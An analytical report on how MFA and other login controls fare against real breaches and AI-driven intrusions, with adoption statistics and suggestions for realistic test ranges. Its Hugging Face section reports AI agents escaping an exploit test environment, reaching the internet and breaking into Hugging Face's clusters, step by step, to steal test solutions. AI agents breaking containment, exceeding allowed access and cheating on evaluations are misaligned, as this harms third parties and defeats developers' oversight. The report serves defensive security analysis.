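Mandiant found that the Snowflake customers had not changed the stolen passwords, turned on MFA or set up network allow lists, which accept logins only from approved places such as the company's offices (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Any one of these measures could have blocked a login with a stolen password from an outside address. An allow list can also protect machine credentials.

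Snowflake has an interest in this account because it puts the fault with customers. But Mandiant also traced the break-in to exposed credentials when it investigated for the organisations that hired it directly, and it found nothing novel or sophisticated about the campaign. Snowflake could also have required MFA earlier than it did.

Connor Moucka pleaded guilty in August 2026. The Justice Department's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider* dates the thefts to between February and October 2024, starting about two months before the first activity in Mandiant's timeline. The conspirators received more than $2.5 million in ransoms. The victim companies lost more than $9.5 million, not counting losses to their customers, who numbered at least 100 million. AT&T alone lost phone and text records for roughly 110 million people and paid $370,000 to have stolen records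 deleted.

### What Snowflake made mandatory, and when

Snowflake made MFA the default for password logins in new customer accounts from October 2024 and promised to block all password-only logins by November 2025. It later moved that deadline to August 2026, then to October 2026 after customers complained that the schedule was too complex. Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* describes the revised stages.

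| Period | New requirement |
|---|---|
| September 2025 to January 2026 | MFA for everyone who logs in to Snowflake's web interface with a password |
| May to July 2026 | MFA for all newly created human users with passwords; no passwords for new software users |
| August to October 2026 | The same rules for existing users |

After the first stage, an existing user needed MFA on the web interface but could still connect through a business-intelligence tool with only a password. So could a thief who had the password, unless the customer had chosen to require MFA there too. If every customer met the October deadline, the last stage closed that route 32 months after the thefts began.

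The rules exempt trial accounts and "reader" accounts, which let outsiders view a customer's data, so both can still use a password alone. The rules also don't affect people who log in through their employer's identity provider, so their protection depends on the employer's settings.

Software users have to switch to another method, such as a cryptographic key. Keboola, a data company, warned customers in *Action Required* that the last stage would reach its service from 7 September 2026 and that older connections still using a password would stop working.

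### Would MFA have ended the attacks?

MFA would very probably have blocked logins with the stolen passwords in both cases. Whether that would have ended the attack depends on what else the attackers could have tried and how much they wanted that particular victim. The table applies this test to the two breaches and three others.

| Breach | What the attackers used | Would MFA have blocked it? | Would MFA have ended the attack? |
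|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Password for an old remote-access account | Very probably | Unclear |
| Snowflake customers, 2024 | Stolen passwords | In nearly all cases | Probably the mass campaign, but not the group's other attacks |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Stolen login for a remote-access portal | Very probably | Only if the attackers had no strong interest in Change |
| PowerSchool, 2024 | Stolen login for a support portal | Very probably | Unclear |
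| Anodot's customers, 2026 | Tokens stolen from a supplier | No | No |

The case for MFA is strongest at Snowflake. If the attackers had tried one stolen password at each of the 165 organisations, and MFA had blocked 98.56% of those attempts, as in Microsoft's sample of leaked passwords, the attackers would have got into about two organisations.

The group also had other methods. Moucka had taken part in voice phishing, in which a caller tricks an employee into giving access, since at least 2020, according to Krebs on Security (2026). An alleged accomplice, John Binns, admitted a 2021 breach at T-Mobile that exposed data on at least 76 million people. The group could have phoned employees and asked for their codes. But each call takes time and can fail, while trying a list of passwords takes very little work, so the group would probably have robbed far fewer companies that way.

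Criminals still use phone calls to get into accounts that require more than a password. Unit 42's *Dialing for Data* (2026) describes members of the Com, a loose network of cybercriminals, who use voice phishing to steal cloud data from healthcare and finance companies and then demand payment.

Change Healthcare is a harder case because it is unclear whether the attackers chose the company or came across a login that worked. A request for a code might have sent opportunistic attackers to another victim, but attackers who had chosen the company could have turned to relay phishing, a phone call or a software flaw. Witty described their movements inside the network as more sophisticated than the way they entered, so they may well have had the skill to try another method. Faster detection would have helped however they got in, because they spent nine days inside the network before running the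 ransomware.

The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which operates a fuel pipeline to the US East Coast, affected 45% of the region's fuel supply, according to Transport Topics' *Colonial Pipeline CEO Defends Cyberattack Response*. The attackers got in through an old VPN (remote-access) account that needed only a password. Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, said the password was complicated and "not a Colonial123-type password", according to Dark Reading's *Colonial Pipeline CEO ransomware attack started via pilfered legacy VPN account*. Colonial didn't know how the attackers had obtained it. If they stole it, a ban on common passwords and a lockout rule would have made no difference.

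MFA would have stopped that login, but deleting the VPN profile would have been even better, because it would also have stopped an attacker who could get past MFA. Blount believed that the profile was not meant to be in use, so Colonial could have deleted it without disrupting its staff's work.

PowerSchool, which makes software for schools, had a similar break-in in December 2024. An intruder used a stolen login on a customer support portal and copied student and teacher records. MFA on the portal would probably have blocked the login, though support employees are also obvious targets for a convincing phone call.

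In April 2026 attackers reached Snowflake customers again, using stolen authentication tokens instead of passwords. They had taken the tokens from Anodot, a company whose software connects to its customers' cloud data. RH-ISAC's *Active Data Theft Campaign Targeting Snowflake Customers via Anodot* (2026) reports that most of the resulting thefts targeted Snowflake, which confirmed that a small number of its customers were affected. ThaiCERT's *Vimeo Confirms Data Breach Linked to Anodot Incident, Impacting Some User Data* (2026) reports that the video company Vimeo, an Anodot customer, confirmed that the intruders had accessed technical data, video titles and some email addresses.

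By then Snowflake had finished the first stage of its MFA programme, but the programme was irrelevant to this attack because the thieves held tokens for software that already had permission to read the data. An allow list that accepted those tokens only from Anodot's addresses might have stopped the thieves, unless they sent their requests through Anodot's systems.

### What a list of breaches cannot measure

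These cases show that criminals exploit missing MFA and that one unprotected account can be enough to cause a disaster, but we can't infer from them how often MFA stops an attack.

Krebs on Security reports that the Snowflake attackers targeted accounts that did not enforce MFA. If they skipped every account with MFA, the list of victims would be the same whether MFA stopped 50% of attempts or 99.9%.

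Suppose the attackers had one valid password at each of 1,000 customers, 800 of which used MFA. They stole data from 165 of the 200 customers without MFA and from none of the 800 with it. Those 800 are evidence of how well MFA works only if the attackers tried their passwords. If they tried all 800 and failed every time, MFA very probably lets through fewer than 0.4% of such attempts.

Snowflake declined to tell Cybersecurity Dive how many customers used MFA or how many still logged in with only a password. Even with those figures, a researcher would need to know which accounts the attackers tried.

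UnitedHealth's figures have a similar problem. Witty said the group repels more than 450,000 attempted intrusions a year, but Bloomberg Government notes that the nature of those attempts was unclear. Some might be logins with the right password that MFA stopped, and others might be automated scans that had no chance of succeeding. Dividing one success by 450,000 attempts would therefore give a meaningless failure rate.

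Publicity adds another bias, because large breaches get more attention than small ones and a missing second factor is easy to explain at a hearing. In some breaches the attacker does get past MFA, and Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons* lists social engineering to bypass it among current threats to cloud systems. A collection of cases chosen because they lacked MFA leaves those breaches out.

The studies of Microsoft and Google accounts are therefore much better evidence for a block rate, despite their own selection problems. The breaches are evidence that attackers look for accounts that MFA doesn't cover, so a company that protects 99% of its accounts may have reduced its risk by much less than 99%. An AI agent could make that search easier, and the AI-driven FortiGate campaign also relied on logins that needed only a password.

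### Why gaps persist under an MFA policy

Roll Call's *Change Healthcare lacked safeguards even as it gave security advice* (2024) reports that UnitedHealth required MFA throughout the group and that Change Healthcare advised other organisations to use it. Yet the portal still lacked MFA 16 months after UnitedHealth bought the company. Before a buyer's security team can apply its policy to an acquired company, it has to find login pages and old software that it didn't build.

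Old systems create the same problem even without an acquisition. Colonial had MFA on some accounts but not all, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Portman Presses President and CEO of Colonial Pipeline*. When an old VPN profile is no longer used, nobody notices that it lacks MFA.

Some of the risk comes from contractors' computers that the company doesn't manage. Mandiant's Charles Carmakal said that infostealers on personal computers had captured many of the Snowflake passwords, according to Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree*. A company can require MFA on a contractor's account, but it usually can't control what the contractor installs on a personal computer.

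Test and demonstration accounts tend to lack multi-factor authentication because they seem unimportant. TechTarget reports that the attackers also got into a former Snowflake employee's demo accounts. Midnight Blizzard broke into Microsoft through a test account too.

A company may also require MFA on its main login page but overlook a second way to log in. Snowflake's *The New Strong Authentication Hub* helps customers find inactive users and people who now log in through an identity provider but still have an old Snowflake password. An employee in the second group might enter a code every morning and not know that the old password works without one.

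If a large company has 200 login points on the internet, and each has an independent 99% chance of enforcing MFA, there is an 87% chance that at least one does not. You can't tell which from the company's policy, so the security team has to list the login points, including those of acquired companies, and try to log in to each with only a password.

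## How many organisations have these controls in place

Official surveys and identity providers' records contain a fair amount of data on how many organisations use MFA, but much less on the other controls. Even the MFA figures range from about a third to nine-tenths, depending on the source and the measure used.

### Official surveys

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) covered 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. Of these, 47% had some form of two-factor login, up from 40% a year earlier. The share was 43% among micro businesses (fewer than ten staff) and 90% among large ones (at least 250). Most UK businesses are micro businesses, so the overall figure is close to theirs. The survey included only 155 large businesses, so the 90% figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

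Simpler measures were more common. Three-quarters of businesses had a password policy and a network firewall, but only 34% had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days, and 33% monitored what users did. About 24% reported having controls in all five areas of Cyber Essentials, a government-backed security certificate, but only 5% held it. Some of this gap exists because few firms have heard of the scheme, but for most of the 24%, the survey answer is the only evidence that the controls exist.

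*Digitalisation in Europe* (2025), from the EU's statistics agency Eurostat, reports that 84% of EU firms with at least ten staff used strong passwords in 2024 and 65% controlled access to their network. According to EU Reporter's *93% of EU businesses apply ICT security measures* (2024), 93% of Finnish firms had at least three security measures, compared with 52% of Greek ones.

National agencies publish figures that come closer to measuring MFA. In the Netherlands, 61% of businesses used two-factor login in 2024, up from 26% in 2021, according to IO+'s *Dutch companies strengthen against cyberattacks but gaps remain*. In Spain, about 35% of firms combine at least two login methods, according to the statistics office INE. The Spanish figure may cover a different year and may leave out firms with no security measures, so the gap between the two countries is approximate.

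### Identity providers' counts

Okta and Microsoft can see whether people use MFA. Liu found that 70% of the staff who log in through Okta used MFA in January 2025. The share was 87% in technology companies, 74% in healthcare and pharmaceuticals, 52% in retail and 42% in transport and warehousing. It was 81% in Hong Kong and 62% in Japan. CRN Asia's *India nears MFA saturation as enterprises shift focus to passwordless security* gives 89.4% for India from the same data.

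Among Okta's customers, MFA use is lower in larger companies. Okta's *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2024* (2024) found that at least 82% of users in organisations with fewer than 300 employees used MFA, compared with 59% in those with more than 20,000. The engineering firm, with 2,000 staff, would fall in a size group where the 2025 figure was 77%. At that rate, about 460 of its employees would log in for a month without using a second factor.

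Microsoft's figure is much lower. In early 2024 one of its vice-presidents said that 38% of Entra ID's monthly active users used MFA, according to Practical 365's *Slowly But Surely Entra ID Multifactor Authentication is Protecting User Accounts*. Microsoft had made MFA free for all customers in 2018, but a year later use had risen to only 1.8%, even counting MFA from any provider. It then began turning MFA on by default for new customers. Use also rose when Okta made MFA compulsory for its customers' administrators, from 91% in January 2024 to 100% by August 2025.

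These counts are already somewhat old. According to Forrester's *Microsoft Makes Passkeys Default* (2026), Microsoft has been enabling passkeys automatically since September 2026 for Entra ID users who rely on text or voice codes, and it will retire its own text and voice services by February 2027.

### Why the figures disagree

| Source | What it counted | Share with MFA |
|---|---|---|
| DSIT | UK micro businesses with any two-factor login, 2025 | 43% |
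| DSIT | UK large businesses with any two-factor login, 2025 | 90% |
| Okta | Users in organisations with under 300 staff, January 2024 | At least 82% |
| Okta | Users in organisations with over 20,000 staff, January 2024 | 59% |
| Practical 365 | Monthly active users of Entra ID, early 2024 | 38% |

In the British survey MFA becomes more common as firms grow, while in Okta's data it becomes less common. Both can be right, because DSIT counted businesses while Okta counted people. DSIT asked whether a business had "any" two-factor login for its networks or applications, so a bank that requires it on one application out of 300 counts as a yes, and large firms nearly always have it somewhere. Large firms also have more old systems and more groups of staff to bring in, which can lower the share of people using MFA in Okta's data.

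Ten-person firms that pay for Okta are also a poor guide to small firms in general, because they have already decided to spend money on logins. Large enterprises often use several identity providers, and Okta's data leaves out MFA handled by the others, so its 59% figure is probably too low.

The person answering a survey may not know which controls their organisation has. In micro businesses, the respondent was usually the owner, the chief executive or another senior manager, and only 3% of respondents had an IT role. About a fifth of all businesses could not say whether they had cyber insurance, which is an easier question than whether every login page requires a second factor.

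Even one provider can produce several MFA adoption figures from the same records. Okta lists the share of customers that have configured MFA, the share of users who have enrolled, the share who used it in a given month and the share of logins that involved it. Suppose a company has set up MFA, 900 of its 1,000 staff have enrolled and 700 used it this month. Its adoption rate is 100%, 90% or 70%, depending on which of the first three measures is used. The share of logins could be lower still if most logins come from trusted offices where the company doesn't require MFA.

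Incident responders and insurers that work from claims see only organisations that attackers have already got into. Estimates in the Microsoft study by Meyer and colleagues imply that about half of the accounts it covered had MFA, but fewer than 1% of the hijacked ones did. An investigator who saw only the hijacked accounts could easily conclude that hardly anyone used MFA. Case data are useful for learning how attackers get in, but a range builder can't use them to estimate how common a control is.

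### The other controls

The British survey covers 15 rules and controls, but not account lockout, rate limits, WAFs or IP reputation blocking. The 74% of businesses with a network firewall don't necessarily have a WAF, because an ordinary network firewall decides which connections to allow and doesn't check web requests for signs of an attack.

Product defaults are a better guide to whether organisations have account lockout. Lockout is on by default in Entra ID and off by default in Active Directory, so a company that uses both can easily have it on one login route but not the other.

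The survey question closest to conditional access is whether a business allows access only through devices it owns. In the UK, 66% of businesses overall and 64% of micro businesses said yes. Many of them are probably describing a rule that staff are expected to follow, since enforcing it in Entra ID requires a paid licence that includes conditional access. Businesses without that licence can still use Microsoft's security defaults, which require MFA. More than 30 million organisations had them, according to a post on Microsoft Tech Community, and most leave them on.

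Website protection depends heavily on the supplier. A bakery on Cloudflare's free plan may have had better protection during the React2Shell attacks than a manufacturer running its own server. Login limits vary widely, even among the popular sites that Li and Wang listed.

### What 90% coverage leaves open

A hypothetical company has 1,000 accounts and requires MFA on 900 of them. An attacker tries a short list of passwords on every account, and each account has a 1 in 500 chance of using one of them. In this example, MFA fails 1.44% of the time, as in Microsoft's leaked-password sample, and nothing else blocks the attempts. If the company had no MFA at all, the attacker would have an 86% chance of getting into at least one account.

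| Accounts with MFA | Chance of a break-in if exempt accounts have ordinary passwords | Chance if one exempt account in 50 has a listed password |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 20% | 87% |
| 990 | 5% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 3% |

Requiring MFA on 90% of accounts helps a lot if the exempt accounts have ordinary passwords, but less if their passwords are weak. Exempt accounts tend to be test logins, shared mailboxes and accounts of people who left, and their passwords may be old and weak. If one in 50 of them has a password on the attacker's list, a company with 90% coverage is about as exposed as it would be with no MFA and ordinary passwords.

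The attacker also has to find the gap, but spraying does that automatically, because the accounts without MFA are the ones that open.

By April 2025, 92% of Microsoft's employee productivity accounts used phishing-resistant MFA, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Reports 92% Adoption Rate for Phishing-Resistant MFA Among Corporate Users*. The remaining 8% may well have had a weaker kind of MFA rather than none. But a figure for employee productivity accounts would not reveal a gap in a test tenant, which is where Midnight Blizzard guessed an account's password in 2023.

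### Two organisations that CISA attacked

In August 2026 CISA published the results of two red-team exercises that it had run at the same time, with similar methods, on a government services organisation and a water utility. Both had asked for the test. The team took over the whole domain at each and reached sensitive business systems and cloud resources.

The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that the first attack began with a web application at the government organisation, where several built-in accounts still had their default passwords. The red team used the application to send phishing emails from an internal address, which gave it a foothold on four workstations. Changing the passwords or requiring MFA on those accounts would probably have blocked the first step.

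After that, MFA for staff offered less protection. The team gained higher privileges through misconfigured certificate settings, which let a user request a login certificate in someone else's name. It found readable passwords for service and database accounts, and Amazon cloud keys that never expired. It also stole a Primary Refresh Token, the sign-in token that Token Protection is meant to guard. It used over-privileged applications to read the security team's email and check whether anyone had noticed the intrusion. Nobody had, because thousands of false alarms had buried the real alerts. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the organisation learned of the intrusion only when CISA told it.

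The water utility's defenders did far better. Three employees clicked a malicious link, and the security team isolated their workstations after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. CISA then had the utility give it the access it would have had without the isolation, much as AISI's ranges give attackers access. CISA found a service account's password in a configuration file, and the account's rights over a domain controller were enough to take control of the domain.

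Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, reports that neither of the two organisations had conditional access for workload identities (the accounts that programs use) or a process for revoking stolen tokens. Either could still have truthfully told a survey that it used conditional access, even if its rules covered only staff.

Two volunteers can't show how common these weaknesses are, but they suggest that in a realistic network some controls work, others don't cover the accounts that matter, and someone has left a program's password in a file.

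### What a representative range would contain

No single network can represent a small firm, a hospital and a large bank, so the table gives a reasonable starting point for each. The MFA row draws on the figures above. The other rows are judgements based on product defaults, the CISA exercises and what each kind of organisation can afford to run.

| | Small firm, 20 staff | Hospital | Large bank |
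|---|---|---|---|
| MFA | One version without it, one with app codes for everyone | On for about three-quarters of staff; missing on an old remote-access page | Required for all staff, with passkeys for administrators; a few forgotten exceptions |
| Conditional access | None | Location and risk rules for staff, none for programs | Managed devices for staff, fixed locations for most programs |
| Account lockout | Cloud default | Cloud default, with a lenient local threshold | Strict in both places; looser for service accounts |
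| Rate limits | Whatever the web host provides | On public login pages | On public services and some internal ones |
| WAF | The host's basic rules | A managed service with default settings | Rules adjusted to the bank's own applications |
| IP reputation | None | Known bad addresses blocked | Reputation scores combined with bot detection |
| Machine credentials | One or two | Many, some readable and without an expiry date | Many, mostly restricted, with some old ones left over |

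The small firm needs two versions, one with two-factor login and one without, because 43% of UK micro businesses report having it. Testers can run both and weight the results by the share of firms each represents. If an agent broke in on 60% of runs without two-factor login and 20% of runs with it, the weighted average for UK micro businesses would also be about 43%. The true break-in rate would be somewhat higher, since some of the firms that reported two-factor login have it on only part of their systems.

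The three-quarters estimate for the hospital comes from Okta's figure for healthcare, which includes drug companies and covers only Okta's customers. A hospital that runs mostly on older local systems could be well below it. The test network should also include equipment and software that staff can't easily take offline, because administrators make exceptions for those systems.

There is less evidence on banks. Okta's *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2023* (2023) placed financial services among the industries that lagged in MFA, along with healthcare and government, and a year later 71% of users at insurers had it. Those figures exclude MFA from other providers, which large banks are likely to use, so it is fair to assume near-complete coverage for the main login page, but not for the whole bank. A builder should leave a handful of gaps among several thousand accounts, such as a test login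 or a portal from an acquired company, and not tell the agent where they are.

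## Two AI-driven intrusions into real networks, FortiGate and Hugging Face

In early 2026, an attacker of modest skill used AI to find and exploit hundreds of forgotten logins around the world that lacked MFA. In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, by a route that MFA for its staff would have done almost nothing to block.

### Weak passwords on 600 firewalls

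Fortinet's FortiGate devices sit at the edge of a company's network, where they filter traffic and often run the VPN that staff use to connect from home. Administrators control them through a management page, which some companies leave open to the internet.

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes how an attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. AWS thinks the attacker was a Russian-speaking individual or small group looking for money. The attacker scanned the internet for the devices' management pages and tried commonly reused passwords. The devices had weak passwords and no second authentication factor, and AWS saw no sign that the attacker exploited a flaw in their software.

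A FortiGate's configuration file contains VPN users' passwords in recoverable form, administrators' credentials and a description of the network. The attacker copied these files, sorted them with scripts written with AI's help, and logged in to the victims' networks. At several organisations the attacker took over Active Directory and copied its full credential database. The attacker also targeted backup servers, which victims would need to recover from ransomware.

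AWS could follow the campaign closely because the attacker left attack plans, victims' data and code on a server that anyone could read. The attacker relied on at least two commercial AI services to write tools, plan attacks and suggest commands. In one case, the attacker gave a model the full layout of a victim's network, along with working credentials, and asked how to get into the remaining systems.

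The plans often failed. The attacker's notes list patched services, closed ports and exploits for the wrong version of an operating system. AWS found that the AI's commands were technically accurate, but the attacker couldn't repair a failed exploit or think of another approach when a network differed from the plan. The notes on one victim described its most important systems as "well-protected". After failures like this, the attacker moved on to easier targets.

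Ordinary patching and closed ports were therefore enough to stop this attacker in some networks. AWS doesn't report how many devices rejected the attacker's passwords, so a block rate can't be calculated for any control. When blocked, the attacker moved on, which shifted the harm to other organisations. Easy targets were plentiful, and the attacker compromised about 15 devices a day for 39 days.

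### From an uploaded dataset to Hugging Face's clusters

Hugging Face runs its services on clusters, which are groups of servers that work as one system. When a user uploads a dataset, programs called workers open it and prepare it for display, so they have to process files from strangers.

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require a model to exploit software flaws, when some of its agents got out of the test environment and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might store solutions to the tasks. The company's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes the whole intrusion as an attempt to steal those solutions. Nobody directed the agents' individual steps, whereas in the GTG-1002 campaign people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

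Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) counts 17,613 recorded actions by the agents from 9 to 13 July. Most failed, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face recovered the actions from logs on an outside server the agents had used as a base, so the true total may be higher. An independent investigation, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, puts the number of agents at 700.

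Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the break-in to its data processing. Together with the technical report that OpenAI published, it gives this sequence:

1. An agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that their accounts could upload files.
2. Agents uploaded a dataset that made a worker return its own local files, including the credentials it used for other systems.
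3. A second flaw in the processing software let agents run commands on workers, 41 of them in all.
4. The agents gained full control of at least one server and collected more cloud and cluster credentials.
5. They used those credentials to enter the company's VPN, its code repositories and other clusters.

The agents went from running code on one worker to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. They downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed related to the test. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets.

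Much of this happened over a weekend. Hugging Face's monitoring software correctly linked the warning signs but rated their severity too low to call the staff on duty. The company has since changed its alerts so that a severe one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

### The six controls in each case

| Control | FortiGate | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| MFA | Absent; would very probably have blocked most of the logins | Irrelevant to the machine credentials the agents used |
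| Conditional access | Absent in effect, because the management pages accepted logins from anywhere | Absent for many machine credentials, but an address list protected the main database |
| Account lockout | Not stated; a few guesses per device would rarely trigger it | Irrelevant to working credentials |
| Rate limits | Not stated; little effect on a few guesses | Not stated; the average pace was low |
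| WAF | Irrelevant to a login with a working password | Not stated; another filter blocked some requests |
| IP reputation blocking | Not stated; could have helped | Not stated; the agents worked through legitimate services |

If all 600 FortiGate devices had required MFA, and it had failed as rarely as in Microsoft's sample of leaked passwords, the attacker would have got into about nine. That rate comes from cloud accounts, so it is only a rough guide to how MFA would perform on firewalls. AWS recommends MFA for all administrator and VPN logins. It also advises companies to take management pages off the internet or restrict access to known addresses. Either measure would have stopped the attacker from trying passwords.

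Account lockout has the same weakness here as against password spraying, because each device counts only its own failed logins. IP reputation blocking might have worked better. AWS lists only two IP addresses for the attacker's infrastructure, and both were active from the first day of the campaign to the last. A shared blocklist could have spread those addresses to other companies within days. The attacker could then have switched to residential proxies, but may not have taken the trouble, having been careless enough to leave the attack plans on a public server.

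At Hugging Face, the agents' average pace would have been below many rate limits. Their 17,613 actions averaged fewer than three a minute over the whole period. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports 7,677 actions on the busiest day, 11 July, or about five a minute. Both figures are below the example limits of 100 requests a minute and 10,000 a day in NIST's guidelines. However, one action can send many requests, so the traffic may have been much heavier in bursts.

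The number of VPN device registrations would have stood out more than the number of requests. According to Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026), the agents used one stolen key to register devices on the company's VPN 181 times. A cap of ten registrations per key would have blocked 171 of these but let the first ten through, and the agents needed only one working connection.

A web application firewall (WAF) would have had trouble with the uploaded datasets because the danger was in their configuration, which did harm only when a worker processed it. Hugging Face had a filter inside the processing software, a list of web addresses from which workers could load data. This filter rejected every attempt to make a worker fetch credentials from the cloud provider's internal address. The agents then told the worker to read its local files, which the list didn't cover.

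The agents did meet one perimeter control that hinders ordinary bots, the CAPTCHA. Swarm traces documents agents trying to build CAPTCHA solvers to sign up for user accounts. They didn't need to sign up for Hugging Face because they already had accounts there through 14 exposed credentials.

### Why MFA doesn't protect machine credentials

The engineering firm's backup program can't answer an MFA prompt. The firm could give the program a second secret instead, but would have to store it where the program can read it, probably on the same server as the first. An attacker who controls that server could copy both.

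At Hugging Face, the agents read credentials that the workers needed for their normal jobs. Delinea breaks the intrusion into 12 steps. In ten of them the agents read something, and in the other two they made new tokens from material they had already read. No step required defeating a login check. Delinea sells credential-management software and has an interest in this interpretation, but OpenAI's account of the sequence supports it.

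A company can't count on keeping a machine credential secret once an attacker controls the machine, so it has to limit what a stolen copy can do.

One way to limit the use of a stolen credential is to make it expire quickly. Amazon's cloud, for example, can issue credentials that last only 15 minutes. The password for one of Hugging Face's internal databases had no expiry date, and the agents logged in with it six minutes after taking full control of a server. A 15-minute password could still have worked if the agents had only just read it, and they could have read each replacement while they controlled the server.

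Short-lived credentials help more when the attacker uses them later or somewhere else. The 14 user credentials were in a public dataset, and would have been useless if they had expired soon after their owners exposed them. OpenAI (2026) says its models also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the incident. Short-lived credentials also make cleanup easier. Hugging Face replaced all the credentials its infrastructure used, even on clusters the agents had never entered, because it couldn't be sure which ones the agents had copied.

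Expiry dates don't stop an attacker who steals a signing key, the key a system uses to create valid tokens. The agents took one from Hugging Face and used it to make new tokens as needed. According to Delinea, the company saw those tokens used only to read the agents' own private datasets, but OpenAI describes one used to download a 731 MB private file from a user's account. A safer design keeps the signing key in a separate service, so other programs can request a signature but can't copy the key. An attacker with access to that service could still misuse it, but couldn't make more tokens after losing access.

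A second approach, narrow scope, gives each credential only the permissions its program needs. One agent obtained temporary credentials for a production server. They let it view that server and the programs running there, but the cluster refused its requests to list other resources or read stored secrets. Elsewhere, Hugging Face's systems denied 84 operations against its credential store and cluster keys. Such refusals take effect immediately, so they work regardless of how fast the attacker is or whether anyone is watching.

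But one program with excessive permissions can undo this protection. At Hugging Face, the software that connects storage to servers was allowed to start new programs anywhere in the cluster. The agents used the cluster's own system to create tokens for that software, which gave them its broader permissions. A company therefore has to check which identities a program can create tokens for, as well as what the program can do under its own identity.

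The third protection is a separate credential for each cluster. An internal service at Hugging Face connected staff and programs to the company's clusters using one credential with administrator rights on all of them. According to Delinea, the agents used that credential to become administrators on two clusters within one second, and then reached most of the others. OpenAI gives a narrower account, with administrator-level access to one connected cluster and a highly privileged program in another. It also reports that the service listed about 54 clusters as possible destinations.

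If each of those 54 clusters had its own credential, stealing one would open only one cluster. But the company would also have to store the credentials separately. The agents found the shared credential in a store of 136 keys and got all of them with one read. If the 54 cluster credentials had been in that store, the same read would have exposed them all.

Limiting where a credential works would also help. The agents took credentials from Hugging Face's servers and used them on machines at two outside hosting providers, and nothing checked where the requests came from. As in the Sysdig case, a rule accepting requests only from the company's own addresses would have blocked them, unless the agents sent them through a compromised worker. Hugging Face's main database had such a restriction, and the agents never managed to connect to it.

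### Skill, goal and point of entry

Basic controls repeatedly stopped the FortiGate attacker, while the agents at Hugging Face barely encountered the login controls. The two attackers differed in skill, goals and entry point.

The point of entry probably explains most of the difference at the perimeter. The FortiGate attacker came through a login page, which a company can close to outsiders or protect with MFA. Hugging Face has to accept files from the public, so its comparable protection is to isolate the program that opens them. Other companies have the same problem on a smaller scale. If the engineering firm lets suppliers upload drawings and a program converts them automatically, an attacker who exploits a flaw in the converter gets whatever access the converter has. MFA on the supplier's account could make it harder for an outsider to upload a malicious file, but wouldn't stop someone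 authorized to use the account.

The agents could use that entry point because they were skilled enough to find previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's processing software and combine them with stolen credentials. The FortiGate attacker struggled even with published flaws, so that person probably could not have broken in through the same upload page. Once the agents were inside, however, many of the weaknesses they used were ordinary, such as excessive permissions, which Delinea thinks a human attacker could also have exploited. The three phases in which the agents spread through the internal network took only 271 recorded actions, about 1.5% of the total. The difficult part was finding a sequence of steps that worked, and the agents could fail thousands of times while looking for one.

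The FortiGate attacker wanted money and could get it from any vulnerable company, so a control that caused an hour's delay was a good reason to move on to another. The agents had a reason to keep going, because they were looking for particular solutions that they believed Hugging Face had, and attacking a less secure company would not have helped. Solving the tasks without those solutions was not much of an alternative, since OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 in the test. The agents' narrow goal also limited the damage, because they had no use for most of the data they could have taken.

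Because the two cases differ in all three respects, they can't show how much each difference contributed. The Hugging Face intrusion allows a slightly better comparison, because it involved two models with the same target and much the same goal. GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy, powered the agent that asked the cluster for wider access and was refused. That agent had got onto the worker by a method other agents had already discovered. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be especially persistent, found ways around such limits and carried out most of the intrusion. This suggests that a model's ability and persistence matter a lot once it is inside. The comparison is still weak, because OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts each model made, and the agents shared their discoveries.

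A similar attacker may also be able to do more now than in the FortiGate campaign. In January a person had to carry out the AI's plans and often couldn't adapt them. By the end of October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) was giving advice on intrusions in which attackers used AI hacking frameworks at machine speed. Such an agent could try to fix a failed exploit itself, so imperfectly patched systems that stopped the FortiGate attacker might not stop it. MFA would still prevent it from logging in to the management page with a guessed password, but it could also look for a flaw in the firewall's software. Taking the page off the internet would protect against both.

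## Whether limits set for human attackers hold against many cheap agents

The FortiGate attacker moved on when a network proved difficult, while the agents at Hugging Face kept trying through thousands of failures. Many security limits work because most attackers eventually give up. If AI agents make it easy to keep trying, those limits may protect companies less than they used to.

### Anthropic's claim about friction

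Anthropic published *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* on 7 April 2026, the day it announced the model. In it, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that defences which work mainly through friction "may become considerably weaker against model-assisted adversaries", because models running at large scale get through tedious steps quickly.

They were writing about protections inside operating systems, not logins or web filters. One of their examples of a hard barrier is a Linux feature that puts the kernel, the core of the system, at a random place in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know where to write. Mythos Preview got past this barrier by finding another flaw that revealed the location. An attacker can get past a hard barrier in this sense, but only with something new rather than more of the same effort, and the same is true of a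 passkey.

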